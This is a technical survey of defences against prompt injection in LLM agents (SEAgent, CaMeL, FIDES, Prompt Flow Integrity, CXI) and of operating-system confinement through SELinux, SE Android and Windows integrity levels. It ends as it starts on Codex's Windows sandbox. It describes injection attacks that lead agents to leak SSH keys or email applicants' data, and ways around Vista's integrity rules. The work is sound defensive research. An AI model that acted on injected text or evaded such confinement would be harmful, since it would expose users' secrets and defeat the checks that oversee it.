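SEAgent's main policy against prompt injection denies a call if a path leads from a tool that returned unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Here, the path would run from the web page through the assistant to the build script. If the administrator had rated edits to the project as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block the edit, as a low-water mark would.

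SEAgent discards the graph and the context after each user request, so a web search made for one request doesn't block work on later ones. When a new request depends on earlier material, a memory component retrieves the relevant messages and restores their arrows in the graph, so any contamination returns with the text.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. They concede that only an oracle knows this set, so SEAgent's policies approximate it. They also assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier. They leave out model misbehaviour by assuming that an agent exceeds its rights only when hostile input prompts it to.

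SEAgent stopped every attack in Ji and colleagues' benchmark tests. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 0.82% against IsolateGPT, an earlier design in which a central model, the hub, plans the task and a separate model runs each application. IsolateGPT flags any attempt by an application's model to use a tool outside the plan. But when Ji and colleagues planted hostile text in a document database that the hub read, 43–55% of those attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT.

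For usefulness, they turned to a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has no attacks:

| | Tools in the task | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls | 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| | 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| | 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | 1 | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| | 2 | – | 18.3% | 0% |
| | 3 or more | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |

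SEAgent clearly beats IsolateGPT here, but Ji and colleagues do not report how many AgentDojo tasks the protected agent finished, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policies that stopped the attacks also hindered the agent's work. When Costa and colleagues enforced a comparable rule on that benchmark, their agent could no longer finish half of the tasks. Ji and colleagues switched off policy enforcement in their tests of SEAgent with several cooperating agents.

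There were only two false alarms, and in both the agent had consulted Wikipedia before it recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the alarms, but it would also let an attacker's text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A model's context doesn't need a web page's integrity label if the page never enters it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the *dual LLM* pattern, which uses two language models. A privileged model plans and has the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

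Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) develops this into a full system, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the build error, the program might go as follows:

1. Fetch the page about the error.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the recommended version number.
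3. Write that number into the build script.

An interpreter runs the program and stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable that the privileged model never reads. It tags the value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call. A prompt injection on the page can change the version number, but it cannot add a step that emails the SSH key to someone.

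The program alone does not protect the values it uses. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to grant their daughter access to the house and said that her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID, and CaMeL carried out the intended steps with that ID. A policy that accepted only IDs from trusted sources would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's legitimate request, because the owner had told the agent to take the ID from the message.

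Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) write in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was far more secure on AgentDojo than defences based on prompts or tool filtering, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. But they found that its protection can fail when one agent calls another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A hostile instruction in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as data. Then the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

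Such failures were rare on Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark for multi-agent systems. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. A new protocol that sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels reduced the rate to 0.0%. As with UMIP's mark on a contaminated file, the label did not stay with the data.

A refusal can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models agents of this kind and checks its proofs by machine. It proves that for one plan with CaMeL-style tags, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But if an attacker can see the refused requests, including their arguments, those arguments can reveal the user's notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

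### FIDES and selective hiding

FIDES hides less from the planner than CaMeL does. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each part's label with the context's label, and substitutes a variable name only for the parts that would lower the context's label. The planner might see an email's date, but only variable names for its subject and body. It can pass a variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model to process it, or inspect its contents and accept a lower label for the context.

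This permits finer policies. A tool that sends messages can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body, so the assistant can send a colleague a summary of a web page without reading the page. The summary might still be wrong, because a hostile page can manipulate the quarantined model.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the ordinary agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

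| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, falling label enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers about 8 percentage points on average but still finishes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Part of the loss came from the model confusing variable names or reading things it did not need. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that their protocol tended to reduce performance less as models became more capable, so the figures for GPT-4o probably overstate what a current model would lose.

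No attack succeeded against FIDES when its policies were enforced, but 21 succeeded when they weren't, because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting a hostile variable and carrying on. This result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, which guarantees that the labels cover the benchmark's attacks. An administrator of a real system would have to assign labels without knowing in advance which fields attackers will use.

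Another gap is that the labels in FIDES record where data came from, but not whether it is enough to justify a decision. In one successful task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the descriptions of the transactions, which were untrusted, but not the amounts. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. It had not read the payment's description, but this broke no rule.

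The formal guarantee for confidentiality is also limited, because it covers data that the agent copies into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are for a language model. Costa and colleagues chose it because a stronger one would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

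### Prompt Flow Integrity and the user's approval

Kim and colleagues' Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) also splits the agent in two, but its untrusted half can have some tools. The trusted agent has an access token for everything the user can reach. The untrusted agent has a restricted token, which might permit web searches or access to one shared folder. Tool results count as untrusted by default, and the trusted agent sees them only as numbered references.

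PFI leaves endorsement to the user. It raises an alert if the trusted agent uses a reference in its final answer or in a tool call that the untrusted agent could not make itself. To follow instructions in an untrusted document, the trusted agent must request them explicitly, and the user must approve the actual text before it enters the trusted context. The alert shows the text, where it came from and what the agent would do with it.

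On AgentDojo, PFI completed 61.86% of the tasks while withstanding every attack on them, compared with 12.37% for an unprotected agent. When PFI failed a task that the unprotected agent completed, it was usually because the model mishandled the references. PFI also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens.

Kim and colleagues report that no attack on PFI succeeded, but they counted an attack as stopped as soon as the user received an alert. By that measure, an agent that raises an alert before every tool call would also stop every attack. PFI's advantage over such an agent is that it raised 1.49 alerts per task instead of 4.11. The evaluation involved no users, so it didn't test whether they would have refused the malicious actions they were alerted to.

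The same scoring complicates the comparison with IsolateGPT. Attackers succeeded against IsolateGPT in 72.16% of AgentDojo tasks in Kim and colleagues' tests, but in only 0.82% of attacks in Ji and colleagues' tests. Kim and colleagues counted a task as successfully attacked if any type of attack on it worked. They also wrote their own implementation of IsolateGPT and added attacks with false information and phishing links, which it was not designed to stop. The two figures therefore measure different things, and neither is a good estimate of how IsolateGPT would perform in practice.

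### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

The main objection to all these systems is that some tasks are impossible if untrusted text is not allowed to influence the agent's next step. A user who asks an assistant to find a program's installation guide and follow it wants a stranger's text to control the assistant.

Costa and colleagues make the objection precise by calling a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. "Send my last three emails to Anna" is data independent, because the agent can pass the emails along as variables. "If one of my last three emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data dependent, because the agent must learn something from the emails to decide whether to make an entry. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks,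 but 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack. Fixing a build error is usually data dependent, since the error message determines which file needs to change.

Some of these tasks are still possible if the plan includes the alternatives in advance. A CaMeL program can contain an instruction such as "if the message asks for a meeting, create an entry". Untrusted text can determine which of the privileged model's branches runs, but cannot add a new one. This works as long as the planner can foresee the choices, which is hard for a bug that nobody has diagnosed yet.

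FIDES offers a narrow form of endorsement for the same situation. The planner sends the quarantined model a question and restricts the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The harness enforces the format and includes it in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but reject free text. With a yes-or-no answer, an attacker controls a single bit, which is too little for a new instruction. That bit may still do harm if it determines whether the agent deletes something, and twenty such questions give the attacker twenty bits. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it, so those results do not measure how well it works.

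Better evidence of origin would help in other cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation and suggests that a signature from an authenticated maintainer could justify a more permissive label. The assistant could then follow the official manual but not an anonymous forum post. However, a signature is only evidence of who wrote the text, and an attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can sign text too.

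FIDES can let untrusted text into the body of an email because the body usually has no effect until somebody reads it, but coding agents also write text that gets executed, such as build scripts. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore separates text that a tool only stores from text that has effects, such as patches, shell commands and configuration files. Its system, CXI, endorses a value for a single purpose. If the log from a failed build contains the name of the broken file, a small trusted program can check that the name is a valid path in the project and release it for use as the path of the file to edit. The agent cannot use the same release to choose a tool or to mark a change as approved. For a patch, CXI requires separate authorisation of the exact change, and then makes sure that the change it carries out is the one that was authorised.

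In 400 test runs on code repositories, agents under CXI completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action. But CXI relies on another program to decide which changes are acceptable. A file path is easy to check, but checking an arbitrary patch would require recognising malicious code. Certifying Karger's endorsers or Clark and Wilson's transformation procedures is hard for the same reason.

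All of these systems also act only on tool calls that pass through the harness, and the harness cannot monitor what a command does once it is running. When the assistant runs the build, the harness can label the output as untrusted, but it cannot stop the build script from reading the SSH key while it runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends adding information-flow labels on top of least-privilege access control. The operating system has to keep the build from opening the key, and type enforcement is the most developed mechanism for this on Linux.

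## Type enforcement in SELinux and Android

Type enforcement replaces integrity levels with a table. Every process has a label called a *domain*, every object has a label called a *type*, and the table lists what each domain may do with each type. The labels are not ranked, so an administrator can let a build process read the project but not the SSH key without deciding how trustworthy any of them is.

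### The argument against levels

Type enforcement comes from the Secure Ada Target, a computer designed for the US government whose hardware was meant to check every access. Early versions used integrity levels much like Biba's. *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (Boebert and Kain, 1985) explains why the project gave them up.

Their main example is a labeller, a program that puts a document's secrecy level at the top and bottom of each page before printing. Printing is secure only if three things hold:

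- Nothing reaches the printer without going through the labeller.
- Nothing alters the page labels afterwards.
- The labeller inserts the right labels.

Checking the labeller's code can show only that it inserts the right labels. The rest of the system determines whether other programs can bypass the labeller or tamper with its output. Boebert and Kain wanted what they called an *assured pipeline*, in which data can get from a source to a destination only through a named program.

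Integrity levels cannot enforce a document-labelling pipeline without exemptions. If raw and labelled documents have the same level, a hostile program that is allowed to edit raw documents can also strip the labels from finished ones. Putting labelled documents at a lower level doesn't prevent this. Putting them at a higher level does, but then information has to flow upwards through the pipeline, and each program in it needs an exemption from the rules. The checker that passes a version number from a web page to the build script needs an exemption for the same reason.

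With domains and types, the pipeline takes three rows:

| Domain | Raw documents | Labelled documents | May start |
|---|---|---|---|
| User programs | Read, write | No access | The labeller |
| Labeller | Read | Read, write | The printer program |
| Printer program | No access | Read | Nothing in another domain |

Only the labeller can write labelled documents, and the printer program can read only those documents. Anyone can confirm this by looking at the table, and no program needs an exemption. One must still prove that the hardware enforces the table, that the labeller works and that the printer program does not change the labels.

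Boebert and Kain also showed that a table can reproduce strict integrity or the ring policy, with one domain and one type for each level. They dismissed Biba's low-water-mark policies as impractical, and their own labels do not change with what a process reads. In their design the table is the last of three checks. If M is the set of rights that the secrecy rules allow a subject s over an object o, A the set that the object's access list allows, and T the table entry, then

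rights(s, o) = M(s, o) ∩ A(s, o) ∩ T(domain of s, type of o)

The table can only take rights away, and an empty cell blocks access whatever the owner of the file has permitted.

For the assistant, the version-number checker could sit between the program that fetches web pages and the editor, whose only access to a page would be through the checker. Greve, Hoffman and Smith (1997) described an email guard built this way, in which type enforcement linked trusted components into a pipeline with one entrance and one exit.

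### Domain and Type Enforcement

Ten years after Boebert and Kain's paper, few systems used type enforcement. In *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX*, Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995) called it flexible and strong but attributed its limited use to the work of administering it. Their company's file server typically ran over 300 processes and stored over 600,000 files, and someone had to choose a label for each. Type enforcement's tables also looked nothing like the directories administrators already knew, and administrators had no established policy to copy, as they did for military secrecy.

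*A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype* (Badger, Sterne and colleagues, 1996) describes Domain and Type Enforcement (DTE), in which administrators write the policy in a small language instead of filling in tables. A file takes the type of its directory unless the policy lists an exception, so a few lines can label a whole disk. Each domain has *entry points*, the programs a process must run to enter it. The policy can also make a process change domain automatically when it runs an entry point, so existing software works without modification.

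Their sample policy is for an engineering firm. Engineers can change specifications but cannot see budgets or labour rates. Project leaders read the rates and write budgets, and accountants read the budgets and set the rates. These three jobs are hard to arrange in order of trust, and the policy does not rank them.

### How SELinux decides

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) is the US National Security Agency's access control module for Linux, and it makes most of its decisions using type enforcement. Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release* traced type enforcement back to Kain.

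Every process and object has a *security context* with four fields: a user, a role, a type and a level. In `u:r:hal_power_default:s0`, the context of an Android power-management service, the type is `hal_power_default`. A process's type is called its domain. SELinux identifies a file by its context because, as Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* points out, one file can have several valid path names.

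Most of a policy consists of rules in one form:

`allow domain type:class { permissions };`

The class is the kind of object, such as a file, a directory or a network socket. SELinux denies access unless a rule allows it.

A new process normally inherits its parent's domain. A program can start in a different domain only if the policy lets the parent execute the program file, allows the parent's domain to change to the new one, and makes the file an entry point for the new domain. A `type_transition` rule makes the change automatic. The entry point requirement prevents a process from moving into a privileged domain and running code of its own choice there.

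Policy authors can also write `neverallow` assertions, which the compiler checks against the allow rules when it builds the policy. Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS* explains that these assertions don't block anything at runtime. One assertion in Android's policy source prohibits rules that would let any domain load a new policy once the system has loaded the first. An assertion like this catches a careless rule that a colleague adds years later, but anyone who controls the source can delete it.

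Linux checks its ordinary file permissions first. If those permissions deny access, Linux skips the SELinux check and logs no SELinux denial. SELinux therefore can't grant the assistant any access its user lacks, and an administrator who looks for attempted break-ins only in the SELinux log will miss those that file permissions blocked.

### A policy for the assistant

Suppose the assistant runs as three separate programs. A reading agent browses the web and saves notes, and an editing agent works on the project. An ordinary program with no language model in it pushes the code. A launcher starts all three. The central rules might look like this:

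```
 1  allow agent_web_t  http_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
 2  allow agent_web_t  notes_t:file { create open write };
 3  allow agent_edit_t notes_t:file { open read };
 4  allow agent_edit_t project_t:file { create open read write

execute execute_no_trans };
 5  allow agent_push_t project_t:file { open read };
 6  allow agent_push_t ssh_key_t:file { open read };
 7  allow agent_push_t ssh_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
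 8  allow launcher_t   push_exec_t:file { open read execute };
 9  allow launcher_t   agent_push_t:process transition;
10  allow agent_push_t push_exec_t:file entrypoint;
11  type_transition launcher_t push_exec_t:process agent_push_t;
12  neverallow { agent_web_t agent_edit_t } ssh_key_t:file { open read };
```

A working policy would need many more lines to cover directories, shared libraries, temporary files, the compiler and the transitions into the other two domains. The editing agent must also reach its model, perhaps through a local program that forwards requests to the provider. Mail would need its own domains.

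A permitted push goes as follows:

1. The launcher runs the push program. Rules 8 to 10 allow this, and rule 11 puts the new process in `agent_push_t`.
2. The program asks to open the SSH key. Linux checks the ordinary permissions, which allow it, because the process runs under the user's login and the user owns the key.
3. SELinux looks for a rule that lets `agent_push_t` open and read a file of type `ssh_key_t`. It finds rule 6, and the file opens.

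Now suppose a web page has tricked the editing agent into adding a line to the build script that copies the key:

1. The editing agent runs the build. Rule 4 allows it to execute project files, but only in its own domain, so the script runs in `agent_edit_t`. So does every program the script starts.
2. The script asks to open the key. The ordinary permissions allow it, since this process has the user's login too.
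3. SELinux finds no rule from `agent_edit_t` to `ssh_key_t`. It refuses, and logs both contexts, the class and the refused permission.

The harness could not have refused this, because it had approved only a command to run the build. If somebody later adds a rule that lets all agents read everything in the home directory, the twelfth rule will stop the policy from compiling.

The policy does not protect the build script. Text from the page reached the notes (rule 2), the notes reached the editing agent (rule 3), and the bad line is now in the project, ready for the next push (rule 5). Strict integrity would have blocked that flow, but also the legitimate fix. Type enforcement lets whoever writes rule 3 decide whether to allow the flow or route the notes through a checker first. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008) describes such a pipeline in SELinux, with a virus scanner between an incoming and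 an outgoing process.

When Git pushes, it can run scripts stored with the project, but no rule lets `agent_push_t` execute project files, so a planted script would not run with access to the key. Rule 7 permits connections to the SSH port on any machine, so the push program should read the server's address from a file that the editing agent cannot change.

### SE Android and the exploits of its day

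Phones were a severe test of type enforcement because users routinely install programs from strangers. Android already gave each app its own Linux user account, so ordinary file permissions kept apps separate. But system services often ran as root, which those permissions barely restrict, and an app could expose its private files by mistake.

*Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2013) describes how Smalley and Craig brought SELinux to Android at the National Security Agency. They put system services and apps into confined domains. They separated apps from one another by giving each app and its files a category, in the level field of the security context, that no other app shared. They also added checks to Binder, which Android apps use to exchange messages. App developers did not have to write any policy, and the whole policy was a small fraction of the size of a desktop Linux policy.

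SELinux normally changes a process's domain when the process runs a new program file, but Android starts apps by copying a process that has already loaded the common code. Because no new program file runs, there is no automatic transition, and Smalley and Craig had to modify Android to set each app's label explicitly. An agent harness has the same problem if it runs its tools as functions inside its own process, because the tools stay in the harness's domain.

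They then tried published exploits against a policy they had written before reading about any of them:

| Exploit | Underlying flaw | Result under SE Android |
|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak, Exploid | A service running as root trusted messages from any program | Blocked at several points, including before the message could reach the service |
| Zimperlich, RageAgainstTheCage | A service failed to give up root when it started another program | The attacker's program ran as root but stayed in a confined domain |
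| KillingInTheNameOf | Programs could make shared system settings writable | Blocked |
| psneuter | Programs could make the same settings unreadable | The change succeeded, but the resulting shell stayed confined |
| Mempodroid | A kernel bug let a privileged program overwrite its own memory | Ran at first but gained no privileges; blocked after a policy addition |

Smalley and Craig assumed that a better-informed attacker would get around each refusal GingerBreak met, so they switched off the rule responsible and let the exploit continue to the next refusal. It eventually obtained a shell with root's user ID but no more rights than before. They also examined Skype, the Opera browser and a security app called Lookout, all of which had left private files open to every other app. The categories would have kept other apps out of those files despite these mistakes.

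These results are impressive, but the complete block on Mempodroid came from rules written for the program it attacked. The original policy had left that program unable to do its normal job. Smalley and Craig also say that SE Android cannot in general stop attacks on the kernel, or anything the policy allows. The slowdown was small. A general benchmark score fell from 4,173 to 4,165, within the normal variation between runs, although creating 1,000 empty files took 0.44 seconds instead of 0.38.

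Android's security documentation records that the system has enforced SELinux on everything since version 5.0.

### SELinux around AI models and agents

Type enforcement has been used before to confine programs that people run on desktop Linux. Linux Pro Magazine's *SELinux Sandbox for Untrusted Programs* reported on a tool by Dan Walsh and Eric Paris of Red Hat for running programs that users did not fully trust. Red Hat sells an enterprise version of Linux that includes SELinux, and most of the published material on SELinux and agents comes from Red Hat or its staff.

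*Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (ADMIN, 2025) tested SELinux on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 with an image classifier behind a web interface, not an agent. Simulated attackers tried to alter the model, run their own workloads, steal files and tamper with directories, first with SELinux only logging violations and then with SELinux enforcing its rules. ADMIN concludes that enforcement blocks unauthorised access, modification and use of computing resources. SE Android's results would lead one to expect this, since an image classifier is a program with fixed needs and nobody can make it misuse its access by giving it instructions.

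Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026) recommends six layers of defence for agents and puts SELinux in the lowest, the platform. The layers above it are a virtual machine for each agent, a sandbox for individual processes, filters on what the model reads and writes, attack testing, and identity and logging. According to Red Hat, SELinux stops a compromised agent from reading the system's password file or opening a raw network socket, whatever user account the agent runs under.

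It also identifies a gap in the platform rules, which apply to a *pod*, a group of containers that run together, and give every program inside it the same permissions. If an agent's main program is allowed to contact a code server, so is a download tool started by a prompt injection. SELinux can distinguish between programs, as the assistant's policy shows, but someone would have to write a domain for each one.

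Red Hat's announcement of OpenShell for OpenShift AI 3.5 presents an early developer preview of a sandbox that identifies which program is making each network request. OpenShell restricts file access with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program limit itself and its children. It also filters system calls and isolates the network. It uses these mechanisms instead of SELinux types to confine programs, while SELinux still protects the host.

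In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026), Red Hat tested OpenShell and a virtual machine separately and together. OpenShell stopped data from leaving but failed when an attack corrupted the kernel it depended on. The virtual machine contained the kernel attack but did not stop data from leaving. SELinux shares OpenShell's weakness because it is part of the kernel. Red Hat offers both products and tested one attack of each kind, but the result follows from how the products work.

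At least one project has written an SELinux domain for agents. PuzzlePod is open-source software that runs agents in containers controlled by a background service. Its first policy put the service and the agents in one domain, and ten of its allow rules contradicted its own `neverallow` assertions. In *Add make rpm, fix SELinux policy*, Red Hat engineer Adam Miller (2026), working with Anthropic's Claude, gave the agents a separate domain, `puzzlepod_agent_t`.

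An automated reviewer then found that two launch files still started agents under the old label, so those agents would have run in the service's domain without the new restrictions. The compiler could not have caught this because the policy was consistent. Miller's change now includes corrected launch files. The reviewer also warned that the new domain lacked permission to run tools that the documentation lists as available, including Python, Git and `make`.

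### What type enforcement cannot distinguish

The Android exploits were recognizable because they did things no app needed to do, such as opening a kind of socket meant for system services, but a hijacked agent may not need to do anything unusual.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives some evidence of how often restricting an agent's permissions stops prompt injection. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that lets a program call only the functions it has explicit permission for. The experiment repeated 358 prompt-injection attacks that had succeeded against an unrestricted agent, this time limiting the agent's permissions to what the user's task needed. The kernel stopped 233 of them, or 65%, by refusing a call. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the injected text that time. The remaining 35 succeeded using only functions that the task required.

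Without an attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks, against 68% for the unrestricted one. The difference was not statistically significant, but a loss of ten percentage points would matter if it held up in a larger test. An SELinux policy for the assistant would probably stop fewer attacks than seL4 did, because it has to allow every task the user might set, not just the current one.

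Requests to remote services are the largest blind spot. Rule 7 lets the push program connect to the SSH port. The kernel can check the port, but because the traffic is encrypted, it can hardly tell an update to one branch from the deletion of another. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its own system for testing coding agents, which approves network destinations rather than the operations a task needs to perform there. Narrowing the list of addresses doesn't solve the problem either. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that an agent with legitimate access to a model provider's address may be able to reach an attacker's endpoint through it.

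Smalley and Craig had encountered this problem within a single phone. Android apps share contacts, photos and other data through a central system service, and the kernel can observe only that an app is exchanging messages with that service. The two tried to carry SELinux labels through to the service's own permission checks, but one request could pass through several programs, and each would have had to keep track of where the request originated. They instead built a separate set of mandatory rules in the layer that interprets the requests. An agent's email server or code host would need its own rules for the same reason.

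*AgentKernel* (2026) observes that a local file write produces the same system calls whether sound reasoning or poisoned memory prompted it. It proposes first examining the agent's intent and the origin of its inputs, then having the kernel restrict the tool and everything it starts to a list of permitted calls. The tool cannot escape that list, but an error in the earlier examination can lead to a list that permits harmful calls.

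A domain also applies to a whole process. If one long-running assistant both answers mail and edits code, its domain needs the rights for both jobs, and it holds all of them the whole time it runs. An attacker can then use a hostile email to exploit the rights meant for editing code. The three-program design avoids this by giving each job its own process. It also avoids a gap that *ContractWarden* (2026) describes, in which an agent opens a network connection before it reads anything sensitive and sends the data out afterwards. The reading agent can open connections at any time, but it can never read the project.

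But the design works only if the jobs can be separated. *Sandlock* notes that a single agent task combines stages that deserve different degrees of trust, and that a legitimate step often needs several risky kinds of access at once. Someone fixing an obscure build error reads a page, changes a line, runs the build and goes back to the page with a new question, perhaps twenty times. In each round, the reading agent has to pass what it learned to the editing agent through the notes file, which can also contain a hostile instruction.

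## Windows integrity levels and agent sandboxes on Windows

Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, introduced Mandatory Integrity Control, which later versions of Windows have kept. It is much simpler than SELinux, where a policy needs a rule for every kind of access a program makes. Mandatory Integrity Control gives every process and object one of a handful of ranked integrity levels, and nobody has to write a policy. Its rules are close to Biba's ring policy, under which a program may read anything but may write only at or below its own level.

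### How Windows checks a level

Nearly all processes have one of four levels:

- **Low:** programs that handle untrusted material, such as the part of a browser that displays web pages
- **Medium:** the ordinary programs a user starts
- **High:** programs that run with administrator rights
- **System:** core services

A process carries its integrity level in its *access token*, the record of identity, groups and privileges that Windows attaches to every process. Windows stores an object's level next to its access list. It treats an unlabelled object as medium, so Microsoft did not have to label hundreds of thousands of existing files, a task that had discouraged administrators from using type enforcement.

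Windows compares the levels before it checks the access list. If the assistant runs at the low level and tries to edit the medium-level build script, Windows refuses the write because low is below medium. It does not check the access list, which gives the user full control of the file.

A new process normally gets its parent's level. If the program file has a lower level than the parent, the process gets the file's level instead, so a downloaded program with a low label runs at low even when a medium command shell starts it. This works less well for interpreted code. When the assistant runs a low Python script, the script runs at medium because the program file is Python itself, which is medium and only reads the script.

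Windows integrity levels only partly fit the term "mandatory", which Loscocco and colleagues reserved for policies in which an administrator controls the assignment of labels. On Windows, a medium process can change the label of any of its user's medium files to low. The rules restrict programs at lower levels, but an assistant running at medium, the default for programs, could lower the protection on all the user's medium files.

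### What the levels leave open

By default, Windows blocks only writing to a higher level. If the access list permits everything, these are the results:

| | Low file, such as a saved web page | Medium file, such as the build script or the SSH key |
|---|---|---|
| Low process | Read and write | Read only |
| Medium process | Read and write | Read and write |

A low-integrity assistant cannot damage the project, but it can read the SSH key, the mail archive and the tax records. It can also send them anywhere, because integrity levels do not restrict the network. Windows has an optional flag that stops lower-level programs from reading an object. It sets this flag on running processes, so that a low-integrity program cannot read passwords from a higher-level program's memory, but not on ordinary files. Setting the flag on the SSH key would stop the assistant from reading it, but would also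 stop the assistant from pushing code.

The other gap concerns trusted programs, which may open files that untrusted programs have written. Chaudhuri, Naldurg and Rajamani (2008), in *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista*, worked out what an attacker can do with this. They wrote Vista's rules as a small formal language, in which processes start other processes, change labels, and read, write and run objects, and found four ways around the write rule or the rule on starting programs:

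- **Write and copy.** A low program writes to a low file, and a medium program copies the contents into a medium file.
- **Copy and execute.** A medium program copies a low program file. The copy is medium, so it runs at medium.
- **Unprotect, write and protect.** A medium program lowers a file's label, a low program changes the file, and the medium program raises the label again.
- **Copy, protect and execute.** A trusted program raises the label of a low program file and then runs it. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' example, a browser saves a virus under the name `setup.exe`, and an administrator raises its level and starts it.

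None of these works without help from a process at the higher level. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore proposed checking only the code of trusted programs. For each object, the programmer declares the lowest level, S, from which its contents may come. Before a trusted program runs, a type checker verifies that the object's label never falls below S and that the program never puts a value from a level below S into the object. Vista's write rule restricts untrusted programs, whatever code they contain. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that this combination keeps untrusted values out of trusted objects and makes Vista's special treatment of low-integrity program files unnecessary.

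The proof covers values that a program copies from one place to another, but not *implicit flows*, in which a value the program reads changes its behavior without being copied. Chaudhuri and colleagues thought implicit flows were too common in a commercial operating system to prevent.

Checking trusted code is a good remedy for a program that installs updates, but it is close to useless for an agent. When an assistant running at medium integrity reads a saved web page and then edits the build script, it performs a write and copy in which it is the trusted program. Even if it copies no text from the page, everything in a language model's context can influence what it writes. A checker would therefore have to either reject the assistant altogether or ignore that influence.

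### Internet Explorer's Protected Mode

Microsoft first used integrity levels on a large scale in Internet Explorer 7 on Vista, a browser that, like an agent, constantly takes in untrusted text and code. Protected Mode ran the browser at the low integrity level, where it could write to little besides a few folders that Microsoft had labelled low for its cache, cookies and temporary files. Anything the browser started also ran at the low level. Chaudhuri and colleagues traced an example in which a virus delivered by a web page runs and tries to overwrite the Windows command shell, but Windows blocks the write.

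Users still wanted to save downloads in their own folders and install add-ons, so Microsoft supplied *brokers*, small helper programs at higher integrity levels that carried out these requests for the browser, usually after asking the user. A broker that saves a download to the user's documents moves low-integrity data to a higher level, so it is the kind of trusted program that Chaudhuri and colleagues wanted to check.

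Protected Mode suited a browser because a browser rarely has to change the user's files. But it did little to keep those files secret, because an attacker who took over the browser could still read them and send them elsewhere. Internet Explorer 10 added Enhanced Protected Mode, which used a newer mechanism called AppContainer to also limit what the browser could read.

### Agents that operate the screen

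Some agents work from screenshots and send mouse clicks and keystrokes. File permissions do not help much against such an agent, since it can open files through the user's own programs.

Before Vista, any program could send messages to any window on the same desktop, and attackers used this to take control of more privileged programs. Vista added a separate rule, *User Interface Privilege Isolation*, that blocks simulated clicks, keystrokes and most window messages from a program to one at a higher integrity level. Accessibility tools such as on-screen keyboards can get an exemption if their makers sign them and the user installs them in a protected folder.

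An agent at medium therefore cannot click in an administrator's window, but it can operate everything else, including the mail program, a terminal, and a browser logged in to the user's bank. An agent at low could operate none of these and would have little left to do. The user probably wants the agent to have access to the spreadsheet but not the bank, and integrity levels cannot enforce this because both windows are at medium. The rule also covers only input. Programs on one desktop still share the screen and the clipboard, so a low program may be able to capture what other programs display.

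### Why OpenAI rejected Windows' own tools

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Its model runs in the cloud, and its harness runs commands on the user's computer with the user's rights. By default, those commands may read files almost anywhere, write only in the *workspace* (the folder where the user started Codex), and use the internet only if the user allows it. On macOS and Linux, OpenAI could enforce these limits with sandboxes that those operating systems already provided.

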